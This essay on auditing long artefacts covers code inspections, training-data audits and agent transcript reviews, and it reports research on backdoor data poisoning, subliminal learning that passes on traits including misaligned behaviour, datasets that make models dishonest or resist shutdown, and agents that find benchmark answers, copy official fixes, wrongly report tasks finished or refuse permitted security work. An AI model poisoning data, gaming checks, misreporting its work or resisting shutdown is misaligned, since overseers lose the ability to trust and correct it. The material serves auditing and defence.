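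More reviewers found more defects in a 1992 experiment by Schneider and colleagues, which Boodoo and colleagues describe. Nine teams of three graduate students inspected the same document. A single team found an average of 35 percent of the defects, and all nine together found 78 percent. A moderator merged the teams' lists and removed only duplicates, so no team could persuade another to drop a finding. But if the teams had found defects independently and all defects had been equally hard to find, nine teams should have found 98 percent. The 22 percent that all nine teams missed were probably hard for everyone to find, and a tenth team would probably have missed most of them too.

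For an audit, these results support having at least two people read each part. Further readers may find more if the auditor keeps every finding until someone has checked it, instead of letting a meeting vote on it. They also make it possible to estimate what the review missed. Two reviewers may find as much as four, as they did at Lucent, but Briand and colleagues' results suggest that two are too few for such an estimate.

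An additional reader may be most useful if they use a different method from the others. Porter and Votta describe an experiment with 48 students and 21 professionals in which some reviewers followed procedures for finding particular kinds of defects. Those reviewers found more defects of those kinds than reviewers who used checklists or no set method, and no fewer defects of other kinds. But an auditor who assigns each reader a different kind of defect can't use the overlap between their lists to estimate what remains, and would have to plant defects of each kind instead.

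## Auditing training datasets

A training dataset is too long to read, but most of its documents are easy to judge one at a time. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data for its OLMo language models. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) reports that the data for one of these models contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. A document of average length takes less than five minutes to read.

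A reviewer can tell whether a web page is in the right language or reveals someone's phone number without looking at any other page. Like the postal addresses, the documents can be checked separately for such defects, so auditors don't have to divide the dataset into modules. They only have to choose which documents to read, or find a way to check them without reading them.

| Method | What it can find | What it misses |
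|---|---|---|
| Reading a random sample | Common defects that a reader can recognise | Rare defects |
| Searching for a phrase | Every exact occurrence, however rare | Anything the auditor didn't think of, or that is worded differently |
| Counting words, languages or duplicates | Unusual totals | Defects too small to change the totals |
| Clustering similar documents | Large groups that nobody expected | Single documents, and bad ones that resemble good ones |
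| Filtering by source | Faults that most documents from a source share | Bad documents from a good source |
| Tracing an output to training text | Documents that resemble the output | Causes that don't resemble it, and defects that no output has revealed yet |

### Common defects in small samples

Sampling works well when defects are common. *Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021) examined 205 collections of text, each in one language or a pair of languages, from five public datasets gathered automatically from the web. Fifty-one volunteers checked 100 random lines from nearly every collection, marking each line as acceptable, in the wrong language, or not language at all. They also marked wrong translations in the collections that paired two languages. One line paired an English sentence about the prime minister of the UK with a Dutch sentence about the prime minister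 of the Netherlands.

In 87 of the 205 collections, fewer than half the lines were acceptable, and in 15 of those the volunteers found no acceptable lines. They read about 21,000 of the 18 billion lines, or one in 870,000. This small share was enough because the precision of an estimate depends on how many lines people read and hardly at all on the size of the collection. If half the lines in a collection are bad, a sample of 100 will give an estimate between 40 and 60 percent about 95 percent of the time.

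Kreutzer and colleagues' use of stratified sampling, in which each language is sampled separately, also mattered. In the mC4 dataset, 72 percent of lines were acceptable when the languages they checked were weighted equally, but 93 percent when they were weighted by size. Eight large languages, all of near-perfect quality, make up over 63 percent of mC4's lines, so a random sample of the whole dataset would have consisted mostly of those languages and made the dataset look healthy. By the rule of three, a random sample needs 30,000 lines to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one line from a language that supplies one line in 10,000.

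Many of the volunteers did not speak the language they were checking and relied on dictionaries and web searches. The work took from under two minutes for 100 lines of good English to two hours for an unfamiliar language. In one dataset, people who weren't proficient agreed with proficient speakers 79 percent of the time about whether a line was acceptable. Readers who make mistakes at that rate can still tell that a collection is mostly junk, but a search for one bad line in a million would fail because nearly every line they rejected would be sound.

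### A fixed number of poisoned documents

Poisoning a dataset means planting text in it to change how the resulting model behaves. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker controlled some percentage of the data, which would get harder as datasets grew. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the percentage matters by training 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The poisoned documents were meant to make a model write nonsense after a certain phrase and behave normally otherwise, a hidden response known as a backdoor.

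The backdoor worked with 250 poisoned documents in models of every size tested, even though the largest trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It didn't work with 100 documents. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training tokens.

Suppose that documents average a thousand tokens, so that 260 billion tokens make 260 million documents. One document in 1.04 million is then poisoned, and an auditor who wants a 95 percent chance of drawing at least one needs a random sample of about

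3 × 1.04 million ≈ 3.1 million documents

Reading the sample at an ordinary pace would take one person about 80 years. On average, it would contain three poisoned documents. If the reader caught all three but also wrongly flagged one in every hundred sound documents, the three would be mixed in with about 31,000 false alarms.

The sample also has to grow with the dataset when an attacker needs a fixed number of poisoned documents. To have a 95 percent chance of drawing at least one of 250 such documents, an auditor must read about 1.2 percent of the collection, whatever its size. For the OLMo data, that is 38 million documents, though Souly and colleagues did not test whether 250 would still be enough to poison a model trained on so much text. A sample of fixed size is enough when the number of defects grows in proportion to the dataset, as bad lines roughly do in a careless web crawl.

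Even a reader whose sample included a poisoned document might let it pass. The reader would easily notice a passage of nonsense, but would have good reason to think it harmless because web data contains so much of it. Kreutzer and colleagues found that, on average across the mC4 languages they checked, 11 percent of lines were not language at all.

The experiments don't show that 250 documents could corrupt a finished chatbot, because Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They did find that more training on clean text gradually weakened a similar backdoor. They also tested only simple behaviours, and a more complicated one may take more documents. But an auditor can't set the detection target by assuming that an attacker would need more than 250.

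### Searching, filtering and describing

An auditor who does recognise one poisoned document may not need to sample any further, because a search will find every other document that contains the same phrase. Liu and colleagues made such searches fast by sorting every position in the data alphabetically by the text that follows it, much as the program in Parnas's example sorted every rotation of a line. In a sorted list of 4.6 trillion entries, a computer can find any phrase in about 42 steps by repeatedly halving the part of the list where it could be. An auditor can therefore find poisoned documents however rare they are, but only after learning what to search for.

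Filters apply a general rule to every document, so they cover the whole dataset, but they may sort documents poorly. Kreutzer and colleagues tried removing lines in the wrong language with a language-identification program. In the worst collections, the median share of lines in the right language rose from 14 to 44 percent, but recall, the share of good lines that the filter kept, fell by 77.5 percent. For two African languages, Lingala and Oromo, the filtered collections were much cleaner but probably too small to use.

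Newer tools describe a dataset in words, so auditors can notice things they hadn't thought to look for. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, passed each text through a language model and recorded which of about 61,500 features became active. A feature is a pattern in the model's activity that researchers have labelled with a concept, such as "mentions of dogs". They compared datasets by listing the features whose frequencies differed most.

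Jiang and colleagues tested the tool on datasets with known differences. An AI judge gave each description 1 point if it matched the true difference, half a point if it was related and none otherwise. The average score was 0.75 for films of different genres and 0.8 for answers in different tones. Asking a language model to describe the differences instead cost two to eight times as much. For comparison, *LatentDiff* (2026) reports that an early method for text agreed with people 76 percent of the time, and that one for images was right in 61 percent of hard cases.

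The same features can show that two things occur together suspiciously often. Jiang and colleagues hid ten texts with odd combinations, such as Croatian with many emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. Their tool found the combinations. A language model that read the texts found them on some attempts but missed them when the order changed. The tool also found a harmless trigger in real training data, where maths questions in a particular format led a model to add "I hope it is correct".

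The result is encouraging because that trigger is the same kind of thing as a backdoor. But the hidden texts made up 1 percent of the collection, about 10,000 times the share of poisoned documents in the sampling example. Given 260 million documents, a tool that ranks patterns by how common or striking they are will produce a long list that somebody still has to read.

### Tracing an output to its source

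Auditors can also start from a model's output and search the training data for matching text. OLMoTrace, which Liu and colleagues built on their sorted index, finds the longest passages in a model's answer that appear word for word in the training data. It keeps the passages with the least common words and shows as many as ten training documents containing each one. The search took an average of 4.5 seconds for answers of about 460 tokens.

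Liu and colleagues rated the documents from 0 to 3 for relevance to the answer, meaning how closely they matched its topic. In the final version, an AI judge gave the first document an average of 1.82 and the first five an average of 1.50. They warn against treating a match as a cause of the answer, since a model can learn a fact from a hundred documents and share a long phrase with a document that isn't among them.

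Exact matching also fails when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that OLMoTrace did well on 7-token code passages but poorly on passages longer than 15 tokens once the variables were renamed. Each new name interrupts a match, and the short fragments between the names appear in many unrelated programs.

Researchers can measure how often tracing finds the true source only if they already know that source. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) therefore had language models write 3,537 encyclopedia articles about things that don't exist, and trained nine other models on them. They asked these models questions about the articles, disguising some questions or surrounding them with irrelevant text, and had tracing methods rank the possible sources. The candidates included decoys on the same topic that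 lacked the crucial fact.

The best existing method included a true source in its first ten suggestions 37.3 percent of the time. Li and colleagues raised this to 52.2 percent with a new method, which they trained on examples labeled with the right source. Auditors of real models seldom have such examples, and the OLMo data contains almost 900,000 times as many documents as the data Li and colleagues used.

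Other methods try to estimate influence directly, for example by calculating how a small training step on each document would change the model's answer. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared twelve methods on seven models. Methods agreed moderately about which documents mattered when they used the same kind of information, but agreed little when they used different kinds, such as shared words and the model's internal activity. An auditor's list of suspect documents therefore depends heavily on the choice of method, and the comparison can't show which list is right.

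### Defects that no single document contains

All these methods assume that something is wrong with particular documents. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from training data even though no particular document has anything wrong with it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) explains the usual procedure. Researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything other than numbers. Then they train a second model, the student, on about 10,000 of the remaining lists. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it says "cat" more often than it did before this training.

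A reader who checked every list would find only numbers. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) give a reason for this in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They measured how often each number came first in a teacher's lists, then drew numbers at random to make new lists that kept only those frequencies. Students trained on the new lists still acquired 40 to 92 percent of the original preference in versions of Pythia, a small language model, and 5 to 36 percent in four OLMo models.

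In Pythia, much of the preference was in how often each number appeared across the whole dataset, which no single list would reveal. More readers would not help, and neither would a larger sample, since a few thousand lists already show roughly the same frequencies as the full set. A computer could compare these frequencies with those in lists from an ordinary copy of the teacher. It might find that some numbers were slightly too common, but the auditor would not learn from this that the student would prefer cats.

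Tracing the answer back would also fail, because a search for text about cats would lead the auditor away from the lists. This is an extreme delocalized defect. The mismatch between seconds and milliseconds in the session program at least becomes obvious once someone puts the lines side by side.

The effect occurs with ordinary text as well as numbers. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports that a teacher model with a preference for dolphins passed it on by paraphrasing text, even after the researchers had checked that the paraphrases were faithful. The student's preference for dolphins rose by 19 percentage points when the text was unrelated to dolphins, and by 18 when the text contradicted the preference. Cloud and colleagues found that a teacher could also transmit misaligned behaviour, meaning a tendency to act against its developers' intentions.

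It is unclear how often this happens outside the laboratory. Nief and colleagues call the effect fragile. When they tested a student with the same opening instructions as in training, it mentioned wolves in 50 percent of its answers, compared with 9 percent before training. Without those instructions, the figure was only 13 percent. The effect also depended on the settings of LoRA, a method that trains a small addition to a model's weights, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues did see it when they trained all the weights of a much smaller model. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) found a strong effect in one family of models, a weaker one in another, and essentially none in a third.

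Tang and colleagues found rare, weak transfer between different kinds of small model, although researchers had first thought that teacher and student had to be copies of the same model. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97 percent of students showed a stronger preference than any student in the comparison group, typically by 35 percentage points. Between Pythia and OLMo, only 14 percent did, typically by 2.5 points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models. For now the main danger is to a company that trains a model on text from a closely related one.

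Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, found a way to detect such a trait without knowing what it is. They had one teacher model produce several datasets for different tasks, trained a copy of the same model on each, and recorded how the weights changed. Each task requires different skills, so the changes from learning them vary, but the trait should push the weights in about the same direction every time. Their method finds the most consistent direction and exaggerates it until the model starts to mention the trait in answers about other subjects. They recovered several animal preferences this way.

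The method always produces some direction, even when there is no trait, so a person has to interpret the result. It also requires several datasets from the same teacher. But it suggests that an auditor could train a model on the data and examine the model instead of reading the data.

Training on ordinary-looking text can also have surprising effects. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, note that a business skills dataset made Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest. They built a program to search for more such datasets, and it found 6,575, each with only about 150 questions and answers. One consists of everyday questions unrelated to distress, but a model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies.

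They then asked 21 machine learning researchers to look at some of the datasets and choose which of eight behaviours each one would cause. Most datasets caused several of the eight, so a random guess would be right half the time. The researchers were right 63 percent of the time. They could have done slightly better by always choosing "resisting shutdown", which 67 percent of the datasets caused. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 86 percent, partly because it often gave that answer.

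These datasets are short enough to read in full, so length can't be the whole explanation. Limited effort may be part of it. The researchers spent a median of 2.6 minutes on each dataset, and in about two-thirds of cases they looked at only the ten examples on the first screen. Giving them an hour would be a fairer test of reading. But they would still have to predict how training on the text would affect a model, and they couldn't do that by checking each answer for mistakes, however carefully.

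### Sources, domains and dates as modules

Dividing a dataset into parts is easy, but step 4 of the argument also requires an interface for each part. The interface might be a language label, a record of where and when the text was collected, the rules used to filter it, or a datasheet, which explains what a dataset contains and how it was assembled.

Dividing the data by language worked well in Kreutzer's audit because a reader could check whether the text matched its language label. Some labels were wrong. In the JW300 dataset, 48 of 417 language codes were for sign languages, but the text was in other languages, mostly English or Spanish. The websites had probably included videos with sign language interpreters. The data labeled as Zambian Sign Language, for example, contained English sentences paired with copies of themselves, and an auditor who trusted the label would have approved it.

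Filter rules are more dependable, because anyone with the data can run the filter again. The mC4 filters dropped pages with fewer than three lines of at least 200 characters and pages that contained words from a list of obscenities. An auditor can rely on both rules and still know too little about the remaining pages to judge the dataset, since a long page of gibberish can pass both.

If auditors treat each web domain as a module, the record would have to state who besides the owner could write there. Domains seem like natural modules because one organisation usually controls each, but *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) points out that people can place text on pages they don't own, so a trustworthy owner is not enough.

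Auditors also cannot safely ignore small sources. The same paper gives Wikipedia's share of a modern training set as 0.067 percent of documents. In a set of 260 million, that is about 174,000 documents, nearly 700 times as many as Souly and colleagues needed. An attacker could also spread 250 documents over 250 sources, and each source would look almost perfectly clean. To rule this out, an auditor has to add up the possible defects across all the sources, and the upper bounds from separate samples would total far more than 250.

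Dates can rule out some problems. If a record correctly shows that someone saved a page in 2015, no language model of the 2020s wrote it, so it can't carry a preference from one. A person could still have poisoned the page.

Provenance records may protect against subliminal learning in a way that reading the data can't. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests tracking where data came from and testing the model that produced it. If the record shows which model wrote a dataset, auditors can question that model about its preferences and keep closely related models from being trained on its text until they have done so. Like writing "in milliseconds" in a function's interface, this records a fact that nobody could see in any of the individual pieces. It works only if the record is true and the auditors test for the right trait.

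Few outsiders have records of this quality. The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* mostly gave the summaries a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. AIAL's larger assessment of 80 summaries, *GPAI Training Transparency*, also reports vague and incomplete information.

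California has its own disclosure law, AB 2013. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all published documents under it. Anthropic's is the most detailed, according to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026). None is specific enough for a reader to work out what the company should change about its data.

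## Auditing long agent transcripts

An agent's transcript is short compared with a training dataset, but its parts depend on one another far more. For *SearchAuditor*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,243 transcripts of AI agents that had searched the web for an answer and got it wrong. The average transcript had 73 messages and 65,000 tokens. Reading at an ordinary pace, one person would need about three and a half hours for a transcript of that length and a little over two years of full-time work for all 1,243.

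As in code, later steps in a transcript use the results of earlier ones. Earlier steps don't depend on later ones, so a reviewer who doubts step 40 can ignore everything after it. Even so, a transcript of 73 messages has 2,628 pairs that might conflict. Programmers usually try to make code readable, but nobody designs a transcript for a reader. The agent writes whatever it needs to continue, and tools supply most of the text. In Liang's collection, three-quarters of the tokens were search results and web pages.

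### A misreading that surfaces nine steps later

Suppose a company asks an agent on 20 May 2026 to stop regular payments to suppliers whose contracts have ended. These are some of the agent's steps.

| Step | What the agent does | What the tool returns |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Opens the list of contracts | "All dates are day/month/year", then 30 suppliers, including "Harlow Ltd, ends 04/07/2026" |
| 4–11 | Looks up the payments to each supplier | Account numbers and amounts |
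| 12 | Writes "Harlow's contract ended on 7 April" and cancels its payment | Confirmation that the payment has stopped |
| 13 | Reports that the task is complete | Nothing |

Harlow's contract runs until 4 July, so the agent should have left the payment alone. The mistake isn't visible in step 3 or step 12 alone. In step 3, the agent opens the right file and receives all of it, but has not yet written anything about Harlow. In step 12, it gives a reason that fits its instructions and then acts on it.

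This is a delocalized defect. To find it, a reviewer must compare the date in step 12 with the file in step 3 and notice the line about the file's date format. Spending longer on step 12 wouldn't help unless the reviewer went back to the file, and nothing in step 12 looks odd enough to prompt that.

Agents often mishandle information they have already found. Liang and colleagues attributed only 23 percent of the failures in their collection mainly to the agent never finding the evidence it needed. In a quarter of all the failures, the correct answer appeared word for word in something the agent had retrieved. A reviewer therefore can't approve a run just because the agent opened the right pages.

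### Choosing what to read

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers now review transcripts, and recommends reading some in full and sampling the rest. Reviewers can sample at random or choose runs by score, such as those that barely passed or those from tasks where repeated attempts gave different results. They can also pick runs that hit a limit or a tool error, and successful runs that took suspiciously few steps, in which the agent may have found a shortcut.

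Choosing suspicious runs is a good way to find problems, but it doesn't show how common they are. The rule of three, for example, applies only to a random sample. Choosing runs by score also depends on the score being right. If an automatic check of the supplier task looked only for a cancelled payment, the Harlow run would pass and auditors might never notice it.

Dubois and colleagues suggest that once something in a run looks interesting, reading about five turns on either side can be more helpful than reading the whole transcript. That should work for a crash or a refusal, which usually has its cause nearby. But in the supplier transcript, a reviewer would miss the mistake by reading five steps on either side of step 12 (steps 7 to 13) or step 3 (steps 1 to 8).

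Reviewers can also apply a written rubric, which defines each label they may give a transcript. In a worked example, Dubois and colleagues investigated why agents did unexpectedly badly on computer security challenges. They read some low-scoring runs and found that agents had declined certain steps as "too dangerous". A search for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" missed refusals phrased differently. The researchers then wrote a rubric with four categories, from an earnest attempt to a persistent refusal, and gave it to an AI reviewer (a language model that reads an artifact and reports to a person).

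Their full procedure has seven steps:

1. Define the purpose of the analysis.
2. Organise the transcripts in a database.
3. Explore them.
4. Refine the question.
5. Build a scanner, which is any automatic way of finding a pattern.
6. Validate the scanner against human labels.
7. Use the results.

Dubois and colleagues tested only the scanner. On 400 transcripts, it had an F1 score of 0.998, out of a maximum of 1, for telling refusals from everything else. F1 combines effectiveness with precision, the share of flags that are correct. But refusals are relatively easy to recognise in a transcript, and the human labels came from the researcher doing the analysis. The team also reworded one category after seeing the results and compared the new version with the same labels, so the second comparison was not independent.

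The other steps are sensible, but the worked example doesn't test whether choosing runs by score reveals more than choosing them at random, or whether five turns are enough. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that much of what people know about this work comes from "informal experiments and anecdotal experience".

### Reviewing failed web tasks by hand

*Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a more thorough human review. WebArena-Lite is a set of 165 tasks on test websites, including a shop, a forum and a map. A program normally scores each run by checking the final answer or the final state of the website. The researchers had an agent built on GPT-5.5 attempt every task in four settings, which differed in their step limit and in whether the agent received written guidance.

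People then reviewed the 468 runs that the program had scored as failures and found that 47 of them, or 10 percent, had succeeded. In many of these the agent had given a correct answer in a format the program didn't accept. Nobody reviewed the 192 runs that the program had passed. The review could therefore only raise the success rate, and a run that the program had passed despite a mistake like the Harlow payment would still have counted as a success.

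In the setting with the most successes, 102 runs had actually failed. Reviewers looked in each one for the first consequential error, which they defined as the earliest action, omission or unsupported belief that substantially reduced the agent's chance of finishing the task in its remaining steps. They didn't count harmless exploration.

The most common error was scrolling up and down a page without learning anything new, which happened in 32 runs. In 13 runs the agent ran out of steps while still exploring, and in another 13 it answered before it had the evidence. In 8 it left a form or an edit unfinished. One agent, for example, entered the dates for a sales report but never ran it.

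In 57 of the 102 runs, the error was a repetition, an action the browser couldn't carry out, or a click that changed nothing. A reviewer can usually recognise these from a short stretch of the transcript. Wrong values and unsupported guesses are harder to recognise, because the reviewer has to compare the agent's answer with what the agent saw earlier.

We don't know how consistently people can identify the first consequential error. Gan and colleagues sent ambiguous runs to a second reviewer and describe how they would measure agreement on runs that two people labelled independently, but they report no figure. Disagreement seems likely, because the definition requires reviewers to judge what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. A programmer can test a suspected bug by fixing it and running the program again, but these reviewers had only the record of a finished run.

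### Finding the step that caused a failure

Several benchmarks now test whether software can find the step where a run went wrong. Liang and colleagues built one from their 1,243 transcripts. In each transcript, a person marked the critical step, the earliest decision that established the failure. Correcting that decision should have made the right answer attainable.

They also needed a rule for misread evidence. If the agent made a bad search, the search is the critical step. If the search was reasonable, the critical step is the first one where the agent misused the results. In the supplier transcript, opening the file was correct, so the critical step is step 12, though a reviewer still needs to read step 3 to see what is wrong with step 12. If the agent had written the wrong date in its notes at step 6, that would have been the critical step.

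In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested their own method on three other benchmarks. The method learns from labelled failures which words and word fragments distinguish the faulty step from the others in the same run. The table gives the highest accuracy that either study reported on each benchmark.

| Benchmark | How the errors arose | Average length of a run | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|---|
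| Who&When Pro | Researchers planted them | 6 steps | 90.9% |
| CatchBench (one part) | Naturally | 9 steps | 37.5% |
| TraceElephant | Naturally | 27 steps | 27.1% |
| SearchAuditBench (Liang and colleagues) | Naturally | 73 messages | 44.9% |

Planted errors were much easier to find, only partly because those runs were short. CatchBench runs were not much longer, yet accuracy on them was less than half as high. When Duan and colleagues hid the words that carried the content of the planted-error transcripts, their method still found the exact step 87 percent of the time, so it can't have needed to understand much of what the agent was doing. Perhaps planting an error changes the style of a step in a way that software can learn to spot.

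The method also did much worse on planted errors from agent systems it hadn't trained on. It found 49.0 percent of the faulty steps, slightly below the 49.4 percent it would have found by always choosing the last step. The same problem arises with seeded defects in code.

The results on natural failures are still much better than random choice, which found the right step 12 percent of the time on CatchBench and 9 percent on TraceElephant. On CatchBench, the true step was among the method's first three suggestions 78 percent of the time, which would give a person a useful place to start. Duan and colleagues compared their method with only three language models, all fairly small, so the strongest current models might do better on these benchmarks.

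Liang and colleagues did use some of the strongest models available. GPT-5.5 found the exact step 38.3 percent of the time when given the transcript and asked. Their best system, also built on GPT-5.5, reached 44.9 percent. It reads the transcript in three different ways, then goes back to the evidence to settle any disagreement. On 300 of the transcripts, replacing that last stage with a vote lowered accuracy from 49.0 to 44.3 percent. The system scored 58.7 percent on the full set when it also got credit for steps that the human labeller considered acceptable answers.

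These scores depend on how accurate the human labels are. In Liang's benchmark, only one person labelled each transcript, so we can't tell how often a second person would have chosen the same step. The labellers also started from errors that an AI assistant had proposed. The researchers left out failures whose cause nobody could identify from the transcript, which were probably the hardest.

Liang and colleagues also ran a test that needs no labels. They took 213 new failed runs by the model Kimi-K2.6, restarted each from the step their system blamed, and gave the agent the system's advice. The agent then reached the correct answer in 17.4 percent of the runs, compared with 9.4 percent when it started over without advice and 5.6 percent when it returned to the same step with only a general reminder to think carefully. The explanations therefore seem useful, even though the system often gets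 the exact step wrong.

All four benchmarks contain only failed runs, and the software is told this. An auditor usually has to find out whether anything went wrong, which is harder. When the software has to choose a faulty step in every run, its accuracy doesn't measure how often it would report a fault in a run that had none.

### Correct flags and missed flaws

The largest of these collections comes from Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. They ran agents built on nine models 21,730 times across nine benchmarks, which cost about $40,000. The records contain 2.5 billion tokens, which would take one person about 65 years to read.

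The researchers searched 2,184 transcripts from four of the benchmarks for particular kinds of behaviour, using Docent, a tool from the research organisation Transluce in which a language model applies a rubric to each transcript. Some agents had looked up the benchmark's answers online, though not all used what they found. Others had made mistakes that would be costly in real use. In a simulated airline booking, one agent charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer whose budget was $1,000.

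Docent also revealed that one of the agent programs for the airline benchmark included actual test questions in the worked examples it gave the model. Nobody could have discovered this from the final scores alone. Kapoor and colleagues had already spent about $1,000 on runs with that program and had to discard the results.

To check Docent, people read between 31 and 49 of the runs it had flagged under each of three rubrics, and agreed with 87, 94 and 100 percent of the flags. These figures measure precision. Kapoor and colleagues did not measure how many cases Docent missed, because confirming a flag is much easier than searching a long transcript for something nobody has flagged.

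An AI reviewer can have high precision and still miss most violations. Suppose 100 of 1,000 transcripts contain a violation, and the reviewer flags 20 transcripts, 19 of them correctly. Its precision is 95 percent, but it has missed 81 violations. An auditor who checked only the flagged transcripts would overlook these misses and conclude that the reviewer was excellent.

To measure how many flaws an automated check misses, people must also read transcripts it did not flag. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) did this for four kinds of benchmark flaw: agents can find the answer without doing the task, their tools break, the answer format is unclear, or the answer is easy to guess. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 looked for these flaws, and five people then checked 742 transcripts, some flagged and some not. The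 study oversampled flagged transcripts and weighted the results to correct for this.

| Flaw | Cases people confirmed | GPT-5.4: effectiveness | GPT-5.4: precision | Sonnet 4.6: effectiveness | Sonnet 4.6: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer available to the agent | 62 | 70% | 39% | 42% | 62% |
| Unclear answer format | 20 | 25% | 37% | 45% | 31% |
| Answer easy to guess | 19 | 93% | 62% | 44% | 69% |
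| Broken tools | 10 | 74% | 16% | 17% | 12% |

When flagging answers that were easy to guess, Sonnet 4.6 had slightly higher precision than GPT-5.4 but missed more than half of the cases, while GPT-5.4 missed only 7 percent. Someone who checked only the flagged cases would have preferred the wrong model. The figures for broken tools are very uncertain because people confirmed only ten cases.

The AI reviewers did find serious flaws. One task in CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, asked the agent to run three programs and report the labels of two lines on the resulting chart. The labels were already written in the code that drew the chart, so the agent read them there instead of running the programs. In SWE-bench Verified, which asks agents to fix real bugs, one agent found the official fix in the project's history and copied it, including the comment that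 explained it.

Many false alarms occurred because the transcript lacked relevant facts. For example, CORE-Bench leaves some software uninstalled because setting it up is part of the task, but GPT-5.4 often reported the missing software as a broken tool. A person who saw only the transcript might make the same mistake.

The AI reviewer's effectiveness could be lower than the table suggests. The people who checked the transcripts could see the AI reviewer's report, which may have influenced them, and any flaw that both they and the AI reviewer missed counted as absent. People can also miss deliberate defects in long records. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that human auditors with 90 minutes each and help from AI were barely better than chance at telling manipulated research records from honest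 ones. The auditors' AUROC was 0.59, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Misses also increase the number of transcripts an auditor needs. Mohl and colleagues calculated how many transcripts with no detected violations would rule out a violation rate of 5 percent or more. Their results match the rule of three, adjusted for effectiveness: 75 transcripts for people who recognise 80 percent of violations and 120 for an AI reviewer that recognises 50 percent. They called these assumptions conservative, but five of the eight effectiveness figures in their results are below 50 percent. At 17 percent effectiveness, the auditor would need about 350 transcripts.

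### Subtasks as modules

If reviewers could divide a transcript into modules, most obviously by subtask, they would not have to compare every step with every earlier one. In the supplier example, the agent has to list the contracts that have ended, match them to payments, and cancel those payments. If the first subtask ended with a list of contracts and their end dates, one reviewer could check that list against the file. Another could then check the cancellations against the list without opening the file.

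The closest thing to this in the WebArena-Lite review is the way Gan and colleagues measured progress. They divided each task into subgoals that a person could verify from the recorded state of the website, and after each step calculated

progress = subgoals verified / total subgoals

Among 40 failed runs that used up all their steps and had enough evidence to analyse, peak progress averaged 56 percent. To verify a subgoal, a reviewer needs evidence that the website reached the required state, but doesn't have to approve every click that led there.

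Progress could also fall, because agents sometimes undid completed work. A reviewer who approves a subtask therefore has to check that its result still holds at the end of the run. Subgoals also don't cover actions the agent shouldn't have taken. An agent that booked the right flight with the wrong credit card would still satisfy the subgoal of booking the flight. A subtask's interface must therefore include the intended result and everything the subtask changed.

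A bigger problem is that transcripts have no information hiding, because the agent can usually see everything that came before. At step 12, it can use anything it saw in steps 1 to 11, including details missing from its summary of those steps. A reviewer who reads only the summary can't tell whether the agent relied on those details.

The agent could be required to record its sources. At step 12, it would have to quote the line of the file that gave Harlow's end date. A program could confirm that the quoted words were in the file, and a reviewer could compare them with the agent's claim. However, an agent that had overlooked the note about date formats would probably quote only "Harlow Ltd, ends 04/07/2026". A reviewer used to American dates would read that as 7 April and approve it. The record would also have to include the note, but the agent had overlooked it, which caused both the misread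 date and the omission.

Agents' accounts of their own work can also be wrong. In 7 of the 102 failed runs in the WebArena-Lite review, the agent wrote in its notes that the task was completely finished. Gan and colleagues therefore treated such notes as the weakest evidence, below the state of the website and the screenshots.

An agent may also depart from its sources without mentioning it. Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026), in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, gave agents arithmetic problems and a calculator that was sometimes wrong. In one run, the calculator returned 5 for 2 × 3. The agent carried on with 6, without repeating the calculation or commenting on the error. Its final answer was correct, but a reviewer who assumed it had used the calculator's result would have misunderstood how the agent reached it.

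A program that looked for repeated calculations correctly reported that this agent had not verified the result, but the report didn't show that the agent had avoided the error. When people reviewed the program's labels, those for verification were the least reliable, with a kappa of 0.29 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Adeniji and colleagues recommend storing each automatic label with the evidence for it, any human corrections, and a record of whether the question made sense for that run and whether the run was cut short.

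For subtasks to work as modules, the software that runs the agent should write as much of the record as possible. It can save exactly what each tool returned and list every file, payment or setting that changed. The agent would add only what the software can't observe, such as which evidence the agent relied on and what it assumed.

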